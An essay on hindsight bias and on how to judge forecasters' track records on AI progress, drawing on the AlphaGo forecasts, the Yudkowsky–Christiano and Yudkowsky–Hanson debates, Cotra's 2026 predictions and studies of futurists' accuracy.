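*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault et al., 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it do. The effect is moderate, and many people in these studies show no bias or err in the opposite direction.

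Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues repeated his second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not find the effect, and Seda's team concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Hindsight bias is probably real, given the large successful replication and the 95 earlier studies, but its size clearly varies with the task and the people.

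Some of the variation may be because "hindsight bias" covers several different errors. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) separate distorted memory ("I said it would happen"), felt inevitability ("it had to happen") and felt foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"). The Nixon study measured distorted memory. Fischhoff's first experiment was closer to felt inevitability, and his second to felt foreseeability.

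A person can make one of these errors without the others. Someone may correctly remember giving a new AI system a 10% chance of passing an exam and still feel afterwards that its success was inevitable. If they then criticise others for failing to predict it, reminding them of their forecast will not help, because they already remember it.

People can face serious consequences when an event they did not predict seems foreseeable in hindsight. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, describes a case from the Italian city of L'Aquila, where an earthquake killed about 300 people in 2009. In 2012 a court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Bernstein suggests that because the court knew the earthquake had happened, it overestimated what the group could have known beforehand. An appeal court later cleared the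 scientists.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people to ignore the outcome barely works. The most successful method researchers have tried is to have people think about how things could have gone differently. Slovic and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people found a scientific study's result less inevitable if they had first considered how they would have explained the opposite result. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave neuropsychologists a patient's history and told some of them the diagnosis. Fewer of them showed the bias if they had to write down one reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct, though some still did.

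Asking people for too many reasons why an event could have turned out differently can make hindsight bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) tested this with the same war in Nepal. People asked to list ten ways the Gurkhas might have won judged the British victory more likely than did people asked to list two. Ten ways are hard to think of, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the Gurkhas never had much of a chance.

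Listing reasons can weaken the feeling that an outcome was inevitable, but only a record can show whether someone said 20% or 60% five years ago. Yudkowsky knew about this research and described the Gurkha experiment in a blog post called *Hindsight bias*. Some years later, he was in a dispute about what forecasters had expected of a Go match.

### What did forecasters expect of AlphaGo?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. In his 2021 conversation with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky used AlphaGo as an example of AI progress surprising forecasters. He recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he had agreed with them and bet accordingly.

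Readers of the conversation looked up the records. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance, and users of Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable for some time. One reader concluded that people should now trust superforecasters slightly more and Yudkowsky slightly less. By the odds rule, the win is evidence for someone who said 65% over someone who said 20%, by 3.25 to 1.

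Yudkowsky replied that anyone can forecast on those sites, whereas he was talking about superforecasters in particular. He linked to a comment he thought he might have read at the time, but acknowledged that this memory could be false too.

The comment gives him some support. It comes from the discussion of Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), where a superforecaster put AlphaGo's chances at 10% and then cut them to 5%. At that point AlphaGo had beaten only Fan Hui, the European champion and a much weaker professional than Lee. The superforecaster pointed out that chess computers had taken nine years to go from first beating an International Master to beating the world champion, and AlphaGo had about five months. Another superforecaster on the site said 8%, but added that the site was technically a game and that the number was partly a way of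 playing it.

A user who questioned both of them noted that other people's estimates were above 60%. The user also doubted that DeepMind would have scheduled the match so soon, with a $1 million prize, if it expected to lose, which was a good argument that required no knowledge of Go.

At least two superforecasters were even more confident in Lee than Yudkowsky remembered, and he may well have read what one of them wrote. But two people are too few to show what superforecasters as a group believed, and nobody in the dispute gave a separate figure for the group. His claim about superforecasters remains unproven, and it poorly describes what forecasters in general expected.

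### Why the date matters

Whether AlphaGo surprised people also depends on when they made their forecasts. The program beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, but DeepMind didn't announce the win until 27 January 2016. The 64% and 65% figures come from people who already knew about that win.

The Metaculus question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015) opened on 22 December 2015, before the announcement. According to the blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast rose from 30% before the news about Fan Hui to 90% after it. Readers of the 2021 conversation put the earlier figure at about 20%, and one wondered whether this was the 20% that Yudkowsky remembered. That would explain the number, although he seems to have meant forecasts made in February, after the announcement.

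Other dated statements suggest that the announcement was a surprise. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that if Go programs kept improving at their recent rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. The Associated Press reported in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016) that experts had expected even a first win over a professional to take ten years. On the day of the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo, unlike robotic cars or the computer victory over the world chess champion, was a sign that advanced AI might arrive soon.

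| When | What people were forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A program beats the world champion | In about a decade (Bostrom) |
| Before 27 January 2016 | A program beats any ranked professional in 2016 | 20% to 30% (Metaculus) |
| After 27 January 2016 | The same | 90% (Metaculus) |
| 8 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 64% (Metaculus), 65% (Good Judgment Open) |
| 12 March 2016, after two games | The same | 98% (Good Judgment Open) |

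The last row can mislead anyone who looks up the question today. The page displays 98% as the crowd's final forecast, but AlphaGo was already two games ahead when the question closed. Someone who didn't know this would think the forecasters had been almost certain from the start.

Judged by the forecasts from 8 March, AlphaGo's victory was the more likely result and is weak evidence about sudden jumps in AI. The case for a surprise is much stronger if we use forecasts from before 27 January. One reader therefore argued that Yudkowsky's mistake hardly mattered, because AlphaGo had surprised forecasters either way. Yudkowsky had said something similar in the conversation itself, attributing most of the shock to the win over Fan Hui and little to the match with Lee.

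But the forecasts from before the announcement were only about 2016, and someone can expect a breakthrough soon without expecting it within a year. Suppose forecasters thought a program had a 30% chance of beating a professional each year until one did. The chance of it happening within two years would then be 1 − 0.7², or 51%. At 20% a year, the chance within four years would be 59%. People with either view would have been surprised by the exact date, but they would have expected the event much sooner than the experts who thought it would take a decade.

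Lee himself expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, though he told reporters he was less sure about a match a year later. After he lost the first two games, opinion became a little too pessimistic about his chances. Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining* gave him a 25% chance of winning another game, but Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) records that he won the fourth.

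In a typical case of hindsight bias, people remember giving what happened a higher probability than they had, as the students in the Nixon study mostly did. Yudkowsky instead remembered forecasters giving what happened a lower probability than most of them had, and said that he had shared their view. This error made his own forecast look bad, but it suited his argument that AI progress takes people by surprise. He may also have misremembered the shock of January as a reaction to the more famous match in March.

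In the same conversation, Christiano said from memory that AlphaGo had been "quite easy to see coming" after an earlier research paper on Go programs, and that people had discussed this at the time. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was on record as predicting the win back then. Christiano said he would search his old comments for mentions of Go.

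## Asking for a dated statement, and writing one that will count

Christiano was right to look for his old comments, because someone who says an event was easy to predict should be able to show what they wrote before it happened. Two months later he demanded the same of Yudkowsky. They argued about it in public comments in November 2021, and struggled to find any questions on which their predictions differed.

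### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky had mocked people who believed Hanson in 2008 and then failed to foresee several breakthroughs: AlphaGo, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano found this condescending and wrong about people like him. He said AlphaGo had hardly surprised him and GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's.

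Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and let Yudkowsky choose. If Yudkowsky's forecasts were about as good as his own where they disagreed, Christiano would take his views more seriously. He suggested test scores one, two and five years ahead, self-driving cars, machine translation and investment in AI. If Yudkowsky could not name anything short of AGI that he expected to predict better, Christiano thought he should stop boasting. A reader of the earlier conversation between Christiano and colleagues said Yudkowsky should either offer bets on similar events or stop treating AlphaGo as a point in his favour.

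Yudkowsky replied that his and Christiano's views would agree for most of the time that remained. He expected "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", while Christiano expected smooth growth to continue to the end. Until then, both would extend the trends they could see. Yudkowsky also thought he had already done well, because events since his debate with Hanson had fit his views better than Hanson's, and his early belief in the importance of AGI had held up better than other people's views. He gave similar credit to Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, for predicting that just making neural networks bigger would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano could earn credit in the same way, without a bet, by writing down his view of the next five years.

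Christiano answered that if they really agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky could not later cite those years as support for his view. He was right, because an event that is equally probable under both views supports neither.

Christiano also doubted that a list of his own forecasts would achieve much. Most of what he expected was dull, and he wanted Yudkowsky to say 20% where Christiano himself would say 5%. He asked what anyone would learn if he made 20 forecasts alone and two of the events happened. Nobody could say whose view had done better without knowing Yudkowsky's forecasts for the same events. Suppose Christiano gave each of 20 independent events a 5% chance, and two happened. If Yudkowsky had given each one 20%, the result would favour Christiano by about 1.4 to 1. If Yudkowsky had said 10%, it would favour Yudkowsky by about 1.5 to 1.

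But Yudkowsky's request was reasonable too. Christiano was also relying on memory, and Yudkowsky told him that it was important to state predictions in advance, ideally where others could see them. A written list would have taken Christiano a few hours, and people who disagreed with him could have added their own numbers.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to a bet on romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be "pretty surprised" if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach their threshold first. Neither gave a probability, and they had not agreed on what counted as a self-driving car. Yudkowsky also thought Chinese chatbot companies might already have passed $1 billion.

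They did better with mathematics. Yudkowsky first said he "would not be surprised at all" if AI won the Olympiad challenge in 2024. Christiano asked how unsurprised he would be, because a 2% chance would hardly be worth discussing. Yudkowsky finally gave a number after another reader mentioned the Metaculus forecast, and this led to the Olympiad forecasts, the clearest comparison the exchange produced. Christiano had said he wanted predictions on record so that they could have a better version of the argument in five years.

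### Does a record count if nobody can score it?

The blogger Jotto999 made a broader complaint about Yudkowsky in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (May 2022), comparing him to a financial pundit who warns that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can know when, and takes credit every time the market falls. For Jotto999, a forecasting record requires predictions that are registered in advance, stated with probabilities, and worded clearly enough for people to agree on the outcome. It also requires enough predictions to rule out luck and cherry-picking. Yudkowsky had made a few bets but had no such record.

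Jotto999 was annoyed that Yudkowsky mocked people who did have such records. DeepMind had just released Gato, an AI system that could both use language and play games, and forecasters on Metaculus had responded by predicting a weak form of AGI much sooner. Yudkowsky wrote of watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had taken six years earlier.

Kokotajlo partly defended Yudkowsky. He thought the forecasters should have moved their dates sooner, because Gato only combined methods that researchers had already published. But one of the forecasters explained that he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to put language and games into one system. When Gato showed that someone would, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. That was a sensible response to news about what researchers were choosing to build, which he could not have predicted just from knowing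 what AI was capable of. No one can check how far ahead of the forecasters Yudkowsky was, because he had not published a date of his own.

Kokotajlo also objected that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed to have a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo believed his own AGI forecasts were better than those on Metaculus, but said he barely had a record to prove it. He thought it was reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

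Yudkowsky had already explained in 2021 why he made so few forecasts. He thinks most of the future is unpredictable and that a great futurist picks out the few things that can be predicted. He illustrated this with an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who forecast in 1988 that AI would match humans by about 2010. In Yudkowsky's telling, Moravec was nearly right about how fast computers would improve. But the date also depended on how quickly people learned to build AI, and on how much computing power AI would need at each level of knowledge, and Moravec could not know either. Some people foresaw nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, but almost nobody correctly predicted the years they arrived, 1945 and 1903.

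This is a good argument against trusting precise dates, and it excuses Yudkowsky for declining many questions, but it doesn't help him claim past events as successes. If he thinks trends break more often than gradualists expect, he can give each trend a higher chance of breaking without knowing which ones will break. If he is right, his numbers will score better than theirs over a large enough set. Yudkowsky also worried that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* gives the obvious reply that he can't know how good his intuitions are until he tests them.

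Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, accused Jotto999 of a double standard. Jotto999 had said that the successes Yudkowsky cited, which nobody could score, were not a track record, but shared a post in which the researcher Ben Garfinkel used equally unscored failures to argue that Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best. Bensinger also thought the definition of a track record was too narrow. The chemist Linus Pauling made great discoveries and later argued badly for huge doses of vitamin C, and both tell us something about his judgement even though he attached no probabilities to them.

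Jotto999 replied that Garfinkel's post was not a track record either, but that when someone suggests he has anticipated events well, others may point out where he seems to have been wrong. That is fair, as long as unscored successes and unscored failures get the same weight. Pauling's discoveries are good evidence he was a brilliant chemist, but they don't show how often his predictions came true.

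Bensinger guessed that even a hundred predictions about AI test scores from each of the leading people in the debate would be only 1% to 10% of the evidence about who reasons well on AGI. A rough calculation suggests this is too low for most readers. Suppose one person gives 70% to each of a hundred independent events, a rival gives 60%, and 70 of the events happen. The result favours the first person by about 9 to 1. If skill at such questions has only a one-in-ten chance of carrying over to AGI, the ratio falls to about 1.8 to 1, or 0.8 bits. For this to be a tenth of the evidence, all the other evidence would have to favour the same person by about 170 to 1.

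Someone who can judge the technical arguments might find them that one-sided. But people who know the arguments well still disagree, so an outsider should doubt that the arguments are so decisive. Bensinger himself allowed that he would change his mind a lot if someone predicted advances in machine learning extremely well for several years.

### Proving when someone said it

A prediction is useful as evidence only if other people can establish what the person said and when. The table ranks five kinds of proof, from strongest to weakest.

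| Kind of proof | What outsiders can check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A public text with an archived copy | The full wording and the date | The author may have published other predictions that failed |
| A registered forecast or bet | The date, the probability and usually the resolution criterion | The question may not match what the person really believes |
| A file whose fingerprint the author published | That the file has not changed since that date | The author may have kept other files secret |
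| A private memo that people describe later | Any passages they quote, and whether witnesses agree | People may quote only the best parts or get the date wrong |
| Memory alone | Nothing | Hindsight bias |

A text ranks above a registered forecast because it usually shows the person's reasoning and what else they expected. But a registered forecast is often better for grading because it includes a number. An ordinary web page is weaker than either because its owner can edit it, so a careful author also saves a copy with an independent service such as the Internet Archive.

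The fingerprint, or hash, is useful for someone who can't publish a prediction yet, perhaps because it would reveal a company's plans. A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and with a good function nobody can find a second file that produces the same string. The author posts the string today and releases the file after the event. Anyone can then run the function on the file and check that it produces the posted string.

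But a hash proves nothing about files the author never releases. Someone facing five yes-or-no questions could write 32 files, one for each possible set of answers, and publish all 32 hashes under different names. One file is certain to be completely right, and the author can release only that one. Authors can prevent this suspicion by posting under their own name and saying in advance how many files there are and when they will release them all.

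### Who foresaw what scaling would do?

Several people can claim to have foreseen that more computing power would produce capable language models. The main events they could have predicted are OpenAI's announcements of GPT-2 in February 2019 and of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, in May 2020.

Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues made the best-documented claim in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020. They measured a model's loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next piece of text, and found that it fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power. By their formula, ten times as much computing power reduces the loss by about 11%. This public, dated and numerical prediction came true four months later, when GPT-3's loss was close to the curve.

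Kaplan and his colleagues had an advantage over outsiders because they also worked on GPT-3. Their formula predicts a model's loss, but not what a model with that loss will be able to do. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, pressed this point in the 2021 exchange, when another reader said that GPT-3 had simply continued a trend. He asked for an example of anyone who had said in 2018 that a model of GPT-2's size would behave as GPT-2 did. Kaplan and his colleagues deserve credit for predicting that bigger models would keep getting better at predicting text, but much less credit for foreseeing which abilities would follow.

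Gwern argued in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that larger networks would keep gaining new abilities. He wrote it in response to GPT-3, so it counts as a prediction only for later models, though its central claim has no deadline or probability. He revises his essays after publishing them, so anyone grading this one should use an archived copy from 2020.

Amodei's claim is the earliest of these and the hardest to check. It rests on "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a memo he wrote for colleagues at OpenAI. Roose reports in *The Essay That Started the AI Race* that the memo dates from 2017 and that OpenAI never published it. Roose quotes some passages, including one that compares making AI to making snowflakes. Nobody can assemble a snowflake from bits of ice, but one will form given enough water and the right temperature and pressure. Amodei argued that researchers should likewise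 stop designing intelligence piece by piece and give a large, simple network enough computing power and experience.

The passages support Amodei's claim that he believed in scaling early. Several early OpenAI employees also told Roose that the memo had changed how they thought about AI. But without the full text, readers can't tell whether it also contains predictions that failed. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that the memo was not about language models in particular, so it is only indirect evidence that he foresaw GPT-3.

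The date is uncertain as well. On the podcast, Amodei traced his hypothesis back to 2017, but he also said that GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, had just come out when he wrote the memo. He may have misremembered either the year or whether GPT-1 was out yet. Both dates are before GPT-2, so the discrepancy matters little here, but it shows why a later description is weaker evidence than a dated file. OpenAI could probably settle the question by releasing the memo with its editing history.

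Amodei has better evidence for a more modest claim. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that he and his future co-founders were "among the first to recognize" the importance of scaling in 2019 and 2020. He co-wrote the January 2020 paper, which anyone can read. Whether they were among the first depends on who else was saying that scaling was important. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar curves in December 2017, showing that the errors of language models and other systems fell predictably as they added training data.

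### How to write a prediction that counts

A good prediction names an event, a deadline, a source that will settle it and a probability. It should also include a rival's probability for the same event, since otherwise a correct prediction may not show that anyone else was wrong.

Take the claim that "AI will soon replace programmers". If AI ends up writing nearly all the code at companies that employ as many programmers as before, believers and sceptics will both say they were right. A version that avoids this might read:

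> The US Bureau of Labor Statistics will report at least 20% fewer employed software developers in 2028 than in 2026. This compares the first annual averages it publishes from its monthly household survey. The forecast is void if the bureau changes how it defines the occupation. I give the forecast a 30% chance, and my rival gives it 5%.

If the fall happens, it favours the author over the rival by 6 to 1, and if it doesn't, that favours the rival by about 1.4 to 1. The threshold is 20% because the survey covers only a sample of households, so a reported fall of 2% could easily be chance.

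The forecast still leaves the cause of the fall open. A deep recession could put a fifth of developers out of work, and the author would get credit for a model of AI progress that had nothing to do with the job losses. One solution is to add a condition, such as total US employment falling by less than 2% over the same period. Both people would then need to give new probabilities, because the event has become less likely.

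Even a question that specifies a number and a source can mislead a forecaster. In December 2024, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted leading AI companies' December 2025 revenue, multiplied by 12 to give an annual rate. As she explained on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she forecast about $17 billion, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion. She had multiplied the survey's estimate for 2024, about $4.5 billion, by the growth she expected. A friend later told her that the true starting figure was nearer $6.4 billion. The same growth from there would have given about $24 billion, so perhaps half of her error came from the survey's low estimate. Forecasters can avoid this problem by stating the growth rate they expect as well as the final amount.

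Deadlines can also make people who predict that something won't happen look better than they should. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 about sceptics who keep saying that some advance is more than five years away and are right until shortly before it arrives. Suppose someone says this at the start of every year for 20 years, and the advance comes at the end of the twentieth. They will have been right 15 times out of 20 without giving any warning. Asking for probabilities helps, because a sceptic who sees the advance getting closer can raise their probability each year.

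### Pairing an easy task with a hard one

Cotra tried a different format for her 2026 predictions. In January she chose five areas and named two tasks in each, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In August she graded all ten early, in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. The table gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

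| Area | 80% task | Verdict | 20% task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Not quite, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
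| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, that matches or beats a favourite of hers | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous, but done "in spirit" |

Pairing an easy task with a hard one shows roughly how far AI has got in each area. An easy task alone can only show that progress was at least as fast as expected, and AI usually just fails a hard one. By August, AI had completed the easy task and arguably the hard one in mathematics, but it had not clearly completed either in logistics. Pairs work less well if the two tasks are too similar, a mistake Cotra later thought she had made with video.

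The verdict in mathematics is ambiguous because of the word "write". By August, AI agents had found checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain the results well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. If AI has done four of the five easy tasks and none of the other hard ones by the end of the year, her Brier score will depend on how "write" is read. It will be 0.16 if the paper counts and 0.10 if it doesn't.

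No source will settle the birthday party question. Fable's answer was that AI had probably organized one without anybody reporting it, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer and called the result unclear. Fable's first answer on the four-minute video was that AI had managed it, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. In January, she could have avoided both disputes by naming a test and someone to run it.

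Her wording also changed between the two posts. In January the AI had to win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player. In August it had to match a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, which is a lower standard. AI had not met either standard, so the verdict stands, but a reader would only notice the change by comparing the August post with the original.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the verdicts alone don't establish this. About 60% of the time between her forecasts and the deadline had passed. If success on each task was equally likely to come at any point before the deadline, her probabilities implied that AI would have done three tasks by then on average, 2.4 easy and 0.6 hard. It had clearly done two, a third fewer than expected. Counting the visual novel and the mathematics paper as well makes four,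 a third more than expected, which fits her estimate. Her estimate would have more support if she had expected most of the progress to come late in the year, which is plausible because AI keeps improving, but she didn't say so in January.

Some people whose views she respects told her in January that her predictions were probably a little too optimistic about AI, but they didn't give their own probabilities. If they had, the results would show how much more credit she deserves than they do. She also cautions that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

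## Choosing which predictions and which forecasters to count

Cotra listed her ten predictions in January and graded all ten in August, so she could not leave out the ones that failed. Most people who say they foresaw AI progress have no such list. They or their admirers search years of articles and talks and quote the statements that came true. Readers select in a similar way when they start following someone because of a successful prediction, since they don't hear of the people whose predictions failed.

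### What selection does to a record

Suppose a commentator has made sixty bold predictions about AI and ten came true. A skilled forecaster would get half of such predictions right, and a guesser one in six. The full record is what we would expect from a guesser, and it favours guessing over skill by about two million to one.

Suppose an admirer quotes only the ten hits. A reader who takes them for the whole record will think they favour skill over guessing by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to one. A reader who knows there were sixty predictions will instead compare how likely a skilled forecaster and a guesser were to get at least ten right. A skilled forecaster almost certainly would, and a guesser would about 55% of the time, so the ten quoted hits favour skill by less than two to one.

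Critics can mislead people in the same way by quoting only failed predictions. Garfinkel collected Yudkowsky's apparent failures in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He accepted that how he found his examples matters for judging how representative they are.

People can also make a failed prediction look correct by quoting only part of it. The software engineer Dan Luu, who studied futurists' records in 2022, gives the example of Buckminster Fuller, the designer who popularized the geodesic dome. Some people credit Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because he expected an accounting system that based wealth on energy, and Bitcoin mining uses energy. But Fuller also said that wealth in this system could only increase and that the whole world would become successful. In the same interview, he predicted that we would send people by radio.

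A forecaster's record is easier to judge when the total number of predictions is stated. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct and links to the full list, so readers can check the miss as well as the hits. However, he chose and graded the predictions himself, and a high score means little if they were easy. For example, Luu gave the economist Caplan a score of 100%, largely because Caplan makes very cautious predictions and bets against other people's bad ones.

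Selecting the forecaster is harder to notice than selecting the predictions. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) describes a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Matthews, then a journalist, wrote afterwards that their interest in AI risk might be a serious mistake. He now says he was wrong and trusts "this specific community" much more.

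Matthews had criticised this community in print eleven years earlier, so he did not pick it because it turned out to be right. But he names three people he met there who later became influential in AI, and he says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to. He may have forgotten people whose bets on the future went badly.

It is also unclear who belongs to the community. Matthews mentions the Extropians, technology enthusiasts who were most active in the 1990s, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong. Yudkowsky and Hanson both took part in the Extropians' mailing list. If we count the Extropians as part of the community, its record looks much worse.

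### Grading a whole document

One remedy is to choose a document and grade everything in it that events have tested. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) does this for a collection of about 700 pages from 2008 to 2013, including the two men's blog posts, a live debate and their later summaries. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI becoming, within weeks or hours, far more capable than anything else. Hanson expected many AIs and companies to improve together, with no single project pulling far ahead.

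The reviewer judged each question by asking which man's view would have left someone who believed it more surprised by what has happened since. This is an informal likelihood ratio, because neither man had given probabilities for most of these questions. The table shows the five verdicts the reviewer considered fairly clear.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
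| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before scientists can copy a human brain onto a computer? | Yes | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
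| Do better algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

Hanson was clearly wrong about Cyc. In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Zack M. Davis adds that Hanson expected AIs to be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing and never needed Cyc.

The verdict on sharing is more doubtful. Hanson was right that designs would become more alike, but only partly right that sharing would become easy. Yudkowsky thought that if two AIs learned about apples separately, their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. The reviewer replies that most leading systems now use the same design, the transformer, and that engineers can merge two versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them. Some readers objected that such merging requires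 models with a shared origin, and that companies usually train new language models from scratch. Others pointed out that hobbyists were already training small models on GPT-4's answers.

Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Modern AI took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose creators used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. The computing power used to train leading systems then doubled about every six months until 2020. Someone who thought a desktop was enough would have been surprised by how much computing power AI companies went on to buy, even if one reader is right that sending today's research papers back to 2008 would have helped researchers more than sending today's chips.

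Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the question is still open. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models are the wrong kind of AI, and that a future design will reach human level after training on something like one gaming chip. He expects that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research will take this design from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence. If he is right, the last decade showed how much computing power language models need, and Yudkowsky could still be right about superintelligence. So far, though, the most capable systems have come from companies with enormous data centres, as we would expect if Hanson were right.

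The reviewer concluded that Hanson did a little better, but warned that the sample was small. The sample is even smaller than it looks, because both questions about sharing depend on whether AI designs become more alike. If we count them as one question, the score is tied at two each.

The result also depends on which questions the reviewer took from the document. The reviewer skimmed parts of it and may have missed important statements. Christiano had compared the two men a year earlier, in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, and chose different questions. He thought Yudkowsky had done better in his general optimism about AI progress and in expecting general methods to beat engineering specialized for each subject. He favoured Hanson on whether a small team could take over the world with AI. Adding these three verdicts to the reviewer's five makes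 the score four each.

The question about small teams led to a long argument. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, argued that small teams could still produce the most advanced AI, citing GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano agreed that fewer than ten people had worked on GPT-2, but answered that GPT-2 was nowhere near taking over the world. In 2023 Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view.

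Davis had a more basic objection to this kind of comparison. He thought explaining afterwards why your view was "less surprised" by events is not much harder than arguing for the view in the first place. It would help to have several people who disagree apply the rule separately, but the earlier disputes suggest they would often reach different conclusions.

Reading the whole document also lets us check what people later say they argued. Years after the debate, Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", which he took as a hint that one general design can handle many subjects. The reviewer searched the document for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find this argument. Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else, but nobody should give him credit for it until someone finds the text.

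### Using somebody else's list

A reader can avoid picking only forecasters who turned out to be right by using a list that someone else made for another purpose. Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were old enough to judge. All of them did badly. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score.

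Luu also compared the futurists with good forecasters to learn what the good ones do differently. He chose the good forecasters from memory, including Bill Gates and the programmer Steve Yegge, and he admits that this could have biased his results. He found that they knew their subjects deeply, while the futurists applied a few big ideas to everything. But people tend to remember experts who turned out to be right and forget equally knowledgeable ones who were wrong, so his evidence that famous futurists forecast badly is stronger than his evidence about what makes a forecaster good.

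Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more positive about futurists. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, and warned against choosing people who are famous for getting big things right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky therefore chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their science fiction.

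At his request, Arb Research, a small firm, searched 475 files covering about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. The table covers predictions about events at least 30 years away, and its percentages exclude ambiguous results. Difficult predictions are those that seemed to go well beyond what people expected at the time.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct overall | Correct on difficult predictions |
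|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% of 17 |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read books. He also thought that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were much easier, such as that nobody would invent time travel.

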